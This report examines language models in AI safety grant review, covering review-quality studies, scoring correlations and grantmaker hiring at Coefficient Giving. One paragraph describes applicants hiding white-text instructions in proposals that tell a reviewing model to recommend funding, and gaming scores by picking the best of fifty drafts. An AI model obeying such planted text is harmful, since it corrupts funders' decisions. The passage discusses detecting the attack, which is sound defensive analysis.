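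The model agreed with the committee on 72 percent of all proposals, but rejecting every proposal would have matched the committee on 66 percent. Part of the problem was that the model kept only 244 proposals, fewer than the committee did. Telling it to keep doubtful cases might have saved many good proposals. The researchers didn't name the model and gave it mainly the projects' objectives, so the result is weak evidence about what the best models can do now. It does show that a funder should count the good proposals a model rejects before relying on it.

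### Checking claims, budgets and plans

AAAI-26, a major AI research conference, ran the largest test of AI-written reviews in late 2025. Each of 22,977 papers got one clearly labeled AI review alongside at least two human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system finished the reviews in less than a day. It examined each paper's argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in separate stages. It could check mathematics by running code and search the web for earlier work, and it critiqued its own draft before revising it.

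The organizers then surveyed authors, reviewers and chairs and received 5,834 responses. On average, respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest gap was in finding technical errors, where the AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher on a scale from −2 to 2. But the AI reviews also contained more technical errors of their own and were more likely to overemphasize minor problems. Among reviewers and chairs, 47 percent agreed that the AI review had found concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49 percent agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 14 percent said it had changed their view of the paper.

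These results are the opinions of people who chose to answer, and a long, detailed review can look more thorough than it is. Still, they suggest that a model can already help a grantmaker check the technical side of a research plan and find earlier work that the applicant overlooked. That would be most useful when nobody on the team knows the subject well.

A grant reviewer has to judge things that a reviewer of a finished paper doesn't, such as whether the budget and timeline are realistic. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) planted flaws, such as an inflated budget or a missing team member, in six real applications to the UK's engineering research council and checked whether a model's review criticized them. The model did best when it reviewed related sections in small groups.

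| Type of planted flaw | Share that the reviews clearly identified |
|---|---|
| Poor fit with the funding call | 53% |
| Budget | 36% |
| Expected impact | 30% |
| Timeline | 27% |
| Clarity | 15% |
| Team's competence | 11% |

Giving the model the whole proposal at once worked less well, as did combining reviews from five invented personas, such as a cost analyst and a methodological skeptic. Across all three methods, the reviews caught about 21 percent of the flaws.

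Thorne and colleagues used a small model that runs on a single graphics card, and a stronger one would probably catch more budget errors. They also didn't ask people to look for the same flaws, so 21 percent may not be far below what a busy reviewer would manage. The low figure for competence may be harder to improve. If someone removes the strongest researcher from a proposal, a reader who sees only the altered text may have no way to tell.

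### Scoring proposals

A model's scores can be useful even when they are not very accurate, because human reviewers also disagree a lot. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) compared six models with the reviewers and panels that had judged 2,267 proposals to two UK research councils in 2023. The researchers had the best model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, score each proposal ten times with slightly different prompts, then averaged the scores.

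| Scores compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Model and one reviewer | 0.19 |
| Two reviewers | 0.24 |
| Model and one panel member | 0.14 |
| Two panel members | 0.38 |

The model came close to matching a single reviewer but was much further from matching the panel members. The panel members probably agreed with each other partly because they had read the same reviews before scoring. They also scored only shortlisted proposals, which are harder to tell apart.

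Thelwall and colleagues suggest that a model might replace one human reviewer in the first stage. Suppose reviewers agree with one another, and with the model, only because they all recognize real quality. Then one reviewer's score would correlate with quality at about 0.49, the combined scores of one reviewer and the model at 0.57, and the combined scores of two reviewers at 0.62. The model would provide nearly two-thirds of the benefit of a second reviewer at almost no cost. If the model and the reviewers agree because they all like confident, well-written proposals, the benefit would be smaller.

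A funder would have to use the model's ranking and ignore the raw scores. In one of the calls, the model's average was 4.7 out of 6 and its scores varied only about a third as much as the reviewers' did, so a fixed bar of 4 would have let nearly every proposal through. Even the ranking is rough. Using it to choose the better of two proposals would match the reviewers' average judgement 57 to 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

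These figures probably understate what is possible now. The research councils' confidentiality rules limited the team to medium-sized models that could run offline, and much stronger models are available. The team also had only two sections of each proposal, not the budget or the section on the applicants.

More text doesn't always help, though. In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, Sandström and Thelwall (2026) scored Swedish medical fellowship proposals from 1994. Thelwall and colleagues report that Gemma's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.33 when it had only titles and summaries, and at 0.24 when it had the full texts. With 142 proposals, that difference could be chance.

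### Summaries and write-ups

Writing the internal memo is probably one of the easier tasks to hand to a model, because the grantmaker already has the facts and can correct the draft. None of these trials tested this directly. The closest evidence is an experiment at ICLR 2025, another large AI conference, in which a model gave reviewers private feedback on their vague or mistaken comments. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, randomly assigned about half of some 45,000 reviews to receive this feedback.

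Of the reviewers who got feedback, 27 percent revised their reviews, compared with 9 percent of the control group. Two researchers then compared the old and new versions of 100 reviews in which the reviewer had adopted most of the suggestions. They didn't know which version was which, and they preferred the new one 89 percent of the time. Acceptance rates did not change significantly. The experiment was run in late 2024 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now several generations old, so today's models could probably give better feedback.

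The feedback improved the reviews, but it gave the reviewers more work. A grantmaker might still save time if better memos meant fewer questions from the colleague who has to approve the grant. But writing a memo is also how a grantmaker discovers that her reasons are weak. If a model turns her notes into a persuasive case, she and her colleague may both miss the weakness.

Summaries carry a similar risk, because leaving out one unusual detail could hide the reason a project is promising or dangerous. A funder could check this with little effort by having staff decide on old proposals from summaries alone, then comparing those decisions with the ones it made after reading the full texts.

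### What AI safety funders use

AI safety funders seem to have published very little about how they use models. In one published example, Manifund asked Claude to rank past regrants. Manifund's staff thought Claude "did a pretty good job" but left two of its top eight choices off their own list of successes. The stakes were low because no applicant's funding depended on the ranking. The exercise also doesn't show that Claude could have picked those projects in 2023, before anyone knew how they would turn out.

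Project Tailwind's automatic filter is riskier. Its relevance test resembles checking whether a proposal fits the call, the task models did best in Thorne's experiment, but its test for AI-generated pitches could filter out a careful applicant who used a model only to correct her English. Another platform, grantmaking.ai, launched recently. Someone involved in it wrote in the discussion of the EA Funds announcement that it was trying to serve needs similar to those the Transformative AI Fund serves, but did not say whether it uses a model to evaluate anything.

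### Applications written by models

Applicants can use language models too. The Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* describes AI agents that could produce a complete application with little effort, drawing on a researcher's published work, the funder's criteria and past winning proposals. Geraint Rees of University College London said that "the marginal cost of producing an application falls to zero," according to Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded*.

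Applications to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's main public research funder, grew by more than 80 percent in seven years while the number of grants halved, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. AI can't explain all of that growth, because it began before language models could write a decent proposal. Rees and his colleague James Wilsdon acknowledge that nobody can yet say exactly how much of the growth AI caused, as Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* reports. They expect that if the trend continues, reviewers will face so many good-looking proposals that their choices will become largely arbitrary.

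For a small team, weak applications that look polished may be a bigger problem than the number of applications. In the example with 1,600 applications, if 100 of the weak ones looked good enough to reach the shortlist, the funder would spend 55 hours on each award even with a model doing the first look, up from 37 hours before anyone used a model.

Applicants may also write for the model instead of for a person. Someone could hide instructions in a proposal, such as white text telling the model to recommend funding. A funder can check for this by comparing the text its software extracts with what is visible on the page. It is harder to deal with an applicant who runs fifty drafts through the same model and submits the one with the highest score.

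Some science funders have banned generative AI in applications, but a ban is hard to enforce and may mostly affect honest applicants. Rees and Wilsdon would rather move away from written proposals and judge applicants and their teams on their research records, according to Academica's *Adapting research grant applications to reduce applicant agentic AI use*. That would make applications harder to fake, but it would favor people who already have a record.

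### Confidentiality and conflicts of interest

By 2024, the US National Institutes of Health and the Australian Research Council had prohibited reviewers from using generative AI to analyze proposals or write reviews, according to Carbonell Cortés and colleagues. The funders were worried about accuracy, confidentiality and bias. UKRI also forbids reviewers to use these tools but lets applicants use them for drafting. Thorne and colleagues criticize this policy because it lets the number of proposals grow faster than the capacity to review them.

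Private foundations can set their own rules. European Union data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions made by software alone. This is one reason "la Caixa" keeps two people in its process.

AI safety funders have an additional reason for caution, because the strongest models mostly belong to the companies that many grantees want to test, criticize or regulate. A funder that uses one may be giving a company's model a confidential plan to audit that company. The contract may forbid the company to read the plan or train on it, but applicants would reasonably want to know that the funder uses the model. A funder can avoid this problem by running an open model on its own computers, though the output is usually somewhat worse.

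The model's scores might also be biased toward the company that made it. Thelwall and colleagues warn that the priorities of a commercial model's creators could influence its judgements. A funder could test for this by swapping the company named in a proposal and seeing whether the score changes.

### Judging people

Some of what a grantmaker needs to know about an applicant is public. A model can search for papers and code in minutes to check, for example, whether she has done similar work before. But a former manager may tell only someone he trusts, and only by phone, that a brilliant researcher drove away two colleagues. Evan Hubinger knew Jesse Hoogland from mentoring him, and a model could not have learned the same things by searching.

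The "la Caixa" program suggests that a written review may reveal little about the best applicants. In 2020, the interviews moved the average finalist 3.79 places in a ranking of 12. Random shuffling would have moved the average finalist about 4 places. Perhaps the panels learned a great deal from the interviews that was not in the proposals, or perhaps the finalists were so close that any new group of judges would have reordered them. Either way, better scoring of the written proposals would have done little to predict the final order.

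Time spent with people also limits how much a model can speed up an investigation. Suppose an investigation takes 40 hours, half for reading, checking and writing and half for interviews, reference calls and negotiation. If a model cuts the first half to five hours, the grantmaker can complete 60 percent more investigations in the same time. If she spends 30 of the 40 hours with people, as she might when searching for a founder, the same 75 percent cut to the remaining ten hours allows only 23 percent more. Luke Muehlhauser wants new staff mostly for that kind of search, so models would do less to ease his staff shortage than to help a fund that mainly responds to applications.

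Small grants could benefit most. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that funders might accept a model's decision alone when a grant is too small to justify an expert's time. At the hypothetical funder where an hour was worth about $5,900, cutting a review from ten hours to one would lower the smallest worthwhile grant for a project twice as good as the alternative from $59,000 to $6,000. Many people who ask for such sums are newcomers with little public record, so the model would have to judge them mainly by their writing, which another model may have produced. Two ten-minute calls, one with the applicant and one with someone who has worked with her, would add 20 minutes and might reveal more than a second reading of the proposal.

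## Whether funders can hire more grantmakers, and what that costs the field

Language models save little of the time grantmakers spend with people, so a funder that wants to search for more founders still has to hire. In spring 2026, Coefficient Giving advertised more than ten posts for grantmakers and senior generalists across five teams working on AI and biosecurity (Coefficient Giving, 2026).

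### The spring 2026 round

Most of the posts didn't require deep technical expertise, and candidates could apply to several teams at once. Starting pay ranged from about $152,000 for the most junior grantmakers to $319,500 for the most senior, according to Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists* (2026). Coefficient extended the deadline from May 17 to May 24 because of "insufficient applications", Luke Muehlhauser wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*.

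A commenter on his post later quoted the rejection email, which gave the total as more than 1,500 applications, and concluded that the shortage was imaginary. In another comment, someone suggested without evidence that Coefficient had extended the deadline to make its acceptance rate look more impressive.

Muehlhauser's explanation and the email can both be true. Many of the 1,500 may have applied after he wrote, or he may have meant that too few suitable people had applied.

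Coefficient Giving doesn't seem to have published how many people it hired from the round. Its staff page *Ed Williams* describes an associate program officer who joined in May, too early to have come through this round. Another staff page, *Samantha Wright*, describes a senior program officer who joined in June, which would have been very quick for a hire from this round.

The AI safety funder bulletin's count of staff on Coefficient's AI grant teams rose from roughly 30 in July to 43 in November. Its estimate of Coefficient's total AI safety staff rose only from 70 to 75, so part of the grant teams' increase probably came from a change in counting method.

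Coefficient kept recruiting after the spring round, which had included posts in U.S. policy. It was soon looking for grantmakers for a new U.S. AI policy team. Coefficient Giving's *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy* describes the new team as a way to expand its ambitions, so the second search doesn't prove that the first one failed. By August, Coefficient was also hiring recruiters and headhunters (Coefficient Giving, 2026).

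### How 1,500 applicants can leave posts empty

When someone asked Muehlhauser why Coefficient didn't hire the runner-up, he said it sometimes did, but never hired anyone below a high bar for "fit for the role". The number of hires therefore depends on how many applicants meet that bar. If one in 200 of the 1,500 applicants met it (an invented rate), Coefficient would have seven or eight candidates for more than ten posts, and some of them might decline. They might also lack the skills for the posts still open, since the China specialist, for example, had to be fluent in Mandarin.

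According to the rejection email, the candidates who stood out had already spent time on AI safety, biosecurity or a related field. They had also proposed projects that were plausibly important and neglected, and had reasoned well about uncertainty in a short written assignment.

The technical team has an even smaller pool to choose from. It wants people who could succeed as researchers, and most of them would rather stay in research. Jake Mendel wrote in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* that when Coefficient offered him his job, he was the only candidate it was still considering. A year later he wanted to hire three or four people and wasn't sure he would find them. Some strong researchers who applied lacked other skills the job required.

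A shortage of managers also limits hiring. Muehlhauser wrote that many generalist posts suit people straight out of university, and named four colleagues who had moved a lot of money within 18 months of arriving. (A reader replied that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford.) But a team can take on only so many beginners before it needs another experienced person to manage them. Coefficient Giving (2025) had already described leadership capacity as an increasingly important constraint when it tried to hire up to four senior generalists.

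A shortage of managers can also justify a higher hiring standard. Suppose a good recruit does 1,000 useful hours of work in her first year, a bad one does none, and each takes up 200 hours of a manager's time. When an hour of the manager's time is worth the same as an hour of the recruit's, hiring someone produces an expected net gain within the year if she has more than a 20 percent chance of being good. If the manager's hour is worth three times as much, the chance has to be above 60 percent. A funder that expects good recruits to stay for years can accept a lower chance.

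Julian Hazell gave another reason for caution. A research organization can check a new researcher's work before publishing it, but a busy manager can't easily check a new grantmaker's judgement about a person or a plan. So funders are slow to give new staff full authority. Hazell thought this was reasonable, but he also said Coefficient had probably made mistakes by hiring too slowly.

### What critics would do instead

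Several commenters wanted Coefficient to hire people slightly below its bar. One doubted that saving managers' time could justify leaving millions of dollars unspent, and suspected that Coefficient was being vain about its colleagues. Muehlhauser had said there were several reasons for the high bar but named only the shortage of managers' time. Mendel expected to lower his team's bar slightly but thought lowering it a lot would do diffuse, long-term harm. He acknowledged his team might be making the wrong tradeoff.

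Neither of them said what that harm would be. The *2025 Letter from the CEO* offers one possible answer. In it, Coefficient Giving said it took inspiration from Netflix, which tries to avoid adding rules as it grows by hiring ever stronger people. Coefficient's lighter approval process works only if it trusts its investigators, so weaker recruits might force it to bring back some of the checks it has just removed. Coefficient could limit this problem by giving those recruits simpler work, such as routine renewals.

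Another commenter suggested hiring more managers first. Coefficient has already done some of this. The spring round included three senior generalist posts, two of them for chiefs of staff who might manage grantmakers and run hiring rounds. In July, Coefficient hired Caleb Watney to oversee its U.S. AI policy work and began building a team under him.

Experienced managers are harder to find than promising graduates, and Coefficient competes for them with AI companies. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that some candidates could earn millions of dollars a year working on safety at those companies. Coefficient was considering making its pay more competitive but would not match the AI companies' pay.

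A third proposal was to test people with tiny grants or part-time work, then give those who did well more money and eventually a full-time job. The commenter who suggested this also wanted Coefficient to refer applicants it had narrowly rejected to other funders where they could gain experience.

This would cost little money. If Coefficient gave 20 of those applicants $50,000 each to grant, the total would be $1 million, about 0.1 percent of what it expects to commit this year. Supervising each applicant for ten hours would take 200 hours of a grantmaker's time. The results would give some evidence of the applicants' judgement of people, but much less of whether they could recruit a founder for a $10 million organization. It might also take years to learn how the grants turned out.

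Failed applications also take up applicants' time. If each of the 1,500 applicants spent three hours on the process (another illustrative figure), their combined time would equal what three grantmakers spend on grants in a year. Coefficient Giving had strongly encouraged people who doubted their qualifications to apply. That can bring in good candidates who underrate themselves, but it also leads to many more rejections. Scott Alexander wrote that he had mostly stopped urging friends who seemed suitable to apply for such jobs, because organizations ask desperately for help and then turn down thousands of smart people. He wanted job notices to be clearer about how much experience was required.

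### How fast grantmaking teams have grown

According to a comment under Hazell's post on grantmaking, the number of Coefficient program staff working on catastrophic risks doubled from 2019 to 2022, then grew to 2 to 2.5 times its 2022 level by the end of 2025. At that rate, roughly 26 to 36 percent a year, a team takes three and a half to five years to triple, while Coefficient's AI safety commitments are on track to nearly triple in 2026.

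Small teams can grow faster than large ones. Coefficient's technical team tripled in a year, and Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten. Adding six people to a team of four is much easier than adding 60 to a team of 40, because each new group needs experienced colleagues to learn from.

If Berger hired the roughly 70 people he planned to in 2026 and most stayed, about a third of Coefficient's staff in November had joined within the year. Departures slow this growth. Several of Coefficient's longest-serving AI strategists, including Ajeya Cotra, left in 2025. Hazell also left, but he joined another funder, so his experience stayed in AI safety.

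People can now try grantmaking in several ways before taking a permanent job. Hazell said fellowships such as Astra, which brings people into AI safety for several months, let candidates find out whether the work suits them. The training program MATS offers placements with Coefficient's technical team, where fellows help lead grant investigations, interview experts and pitch neglected research to possible grantees. Fellows get about as much freedom as a newly hired grantmaker, so a placement should give both them and the team a good idea of how they would do in the job.

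These placements also take time from people who are already too busy. Two of the four mentors listed for the MATS placements, Mendel and Max Nadeau, are program officers on the technical team. The placements are a good use of that time if fellows go on to make grants, but a poor one for Coefficient if most return to research.

Part-time rounds at the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons let people practice grantmaking without leaving their jobs. A course could reach more people. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post was looking for grantmakers to help create a course for BlueDot Impact on the basics of AI safety grantmaking, and someone with decades of grantmaking experience offered to help. A course could teach students about budgets, reference calls and legal rules. It would be less useful for teaching them which founders to back, and graduates would still need a manager.

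### What a researcher gives up

Hazell asked people choosing between research and grantmaking to estimate what they could achieve in a year with $10 million to $30 million to grant, beyond what would have happened without them. He suggested comparing that with a year of their own research or policy work. He thought many people underrated grantmaking, but he didn't claim his argument was conclusive.

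Whether the field gains when a researcher becomes a grantmaker depends on how much of the money funders would have granted without her, how much better she chooses grants, and what research she would have produced.

Suppose a researcher becomes a grantmaker and directs $20 million in her first year. The figures in this example are invented, and value is measured in dollars of the funder's ordinary grants. Without her, the funder would have granted $5 million of this later. Granting it now does 30 percent more good, a gain of $1.5 million. Her colleagues would have granted the other $15 million anyway, but she finds projects that are 5 percent better, which adds $750,000.

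Her total contribution is $2.25 million, or $1,500 an hour if she works 1,500 hours. Training her takes 200 hours of her colleagues' time, which costs $300,000 at the same rate, so her net contribution is $1.95 million.

As a researcher, she would cost $300,000 a year and do three times as much good as the same money spent on ordinary grants, so her year of research would be worth $900,000. If the two jobs cost about the same, her move produces a net gain of about $1 million.

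Other assumptions give very different answers.

| Share of the $20 million that would otherwise wait | How much better she chooses with the rest | Value of her grantmaking year |
|---|---|---|
| None | No better | −$0.3 million |
| None | 5 percent | $0.7 million |
| A quarter | 5 percent | $1.95 million |
| A quarter | 20 percent | $4.2 million |
| All of it | – | $5.7 million |

In the first two rows, she should stay in research. If her grant choices are 5 percent better, she does more good as a grantmaker once 4 percent of the money would otherwise have been delayed. But if her research were worth $3 million a year, that share would have to be 46 percent.

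The first assumption is probably less favorable to new grantmakers than Coefficient's recruiting suggests. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 with the staff it already had. If one recruit had turned down the job, her colleagues could probably have given out much of the money she would have handled by making larger grants. They would have had more trouble replacing her if her job had been to search for founders or to work in a subject nobody else on the team understood.

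One of Mendel's colleagues thought Mendel had obviously done far more for theory and interpretability as a grantmaker than he would have as a researcher, because he had funded dozens of projects by capable people, many of whom would not otherwise have worked on AI safety. If that is right, the gain from better choices can be much larger than 5 percent. But the colleague was supporting a hiring appeal, and nobody can observe the research Mendel would have done.

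A researcher's output is especially hard to estimate because a few projects may matter far more than the rest. Suppose a year of her research has a 5 percent chance of being worth $30 million and is otherwise worth $300,000. On average it is worth almost $1.8 million, nearly as much as the year of grantmaking in the main example. Someone with an unusually promising research idea may therefore do better to pursue it, even if most researchers with similar records would do more good as grantmakers.

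The field could spare some people. Marcus Abramovitch estimated that roughly 1,400 people work full-time on AI safety, so if funders recruited 40 more grantmakers from among them, the field would lose less than 3 percent of its workers. But funders want people with good judgement, wide networks and the drive to start things, and those people might otherwise run organizations. Hazell thought founding and expanding very ambitious organizations was probably even more neglected than grantmaking, and that the choice might be close for someone who could either do that or take a senior grantmaking job.

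Even a successful hire can leave a gap elsewhere. When Coefficient Giving hired Caleb Watney, the Institute for Progress lost an experienced leader. Watney had co-founded and co-led the think tank, which Coefficient had supported from early on, according to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026).

Part-time work avoids some of this loss. A commenter on Mendel's post had sent Coefficient a list of about ten people with a strong grasp of the hard technical problems in alignment. Many of them didn't want to give up research but were interested in regranting. Part-time work would also fit Caleb Parikh's view that full-time grantmaking can dull the judgement that good grants require.

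The field loses least when funders hire people who weren't working on AI safety. Wright had funded climate communications at another foundation, so she knew how to make grants and left no safety project behind. But a hiring process that favors people who know the field will tend to choose the people other safety organizations would miss most. An experienced grantmaker from climate or global health who needs six months to learn the subject may be a better recruit for AI safety as a whole than a good safety researcher who could start next week.
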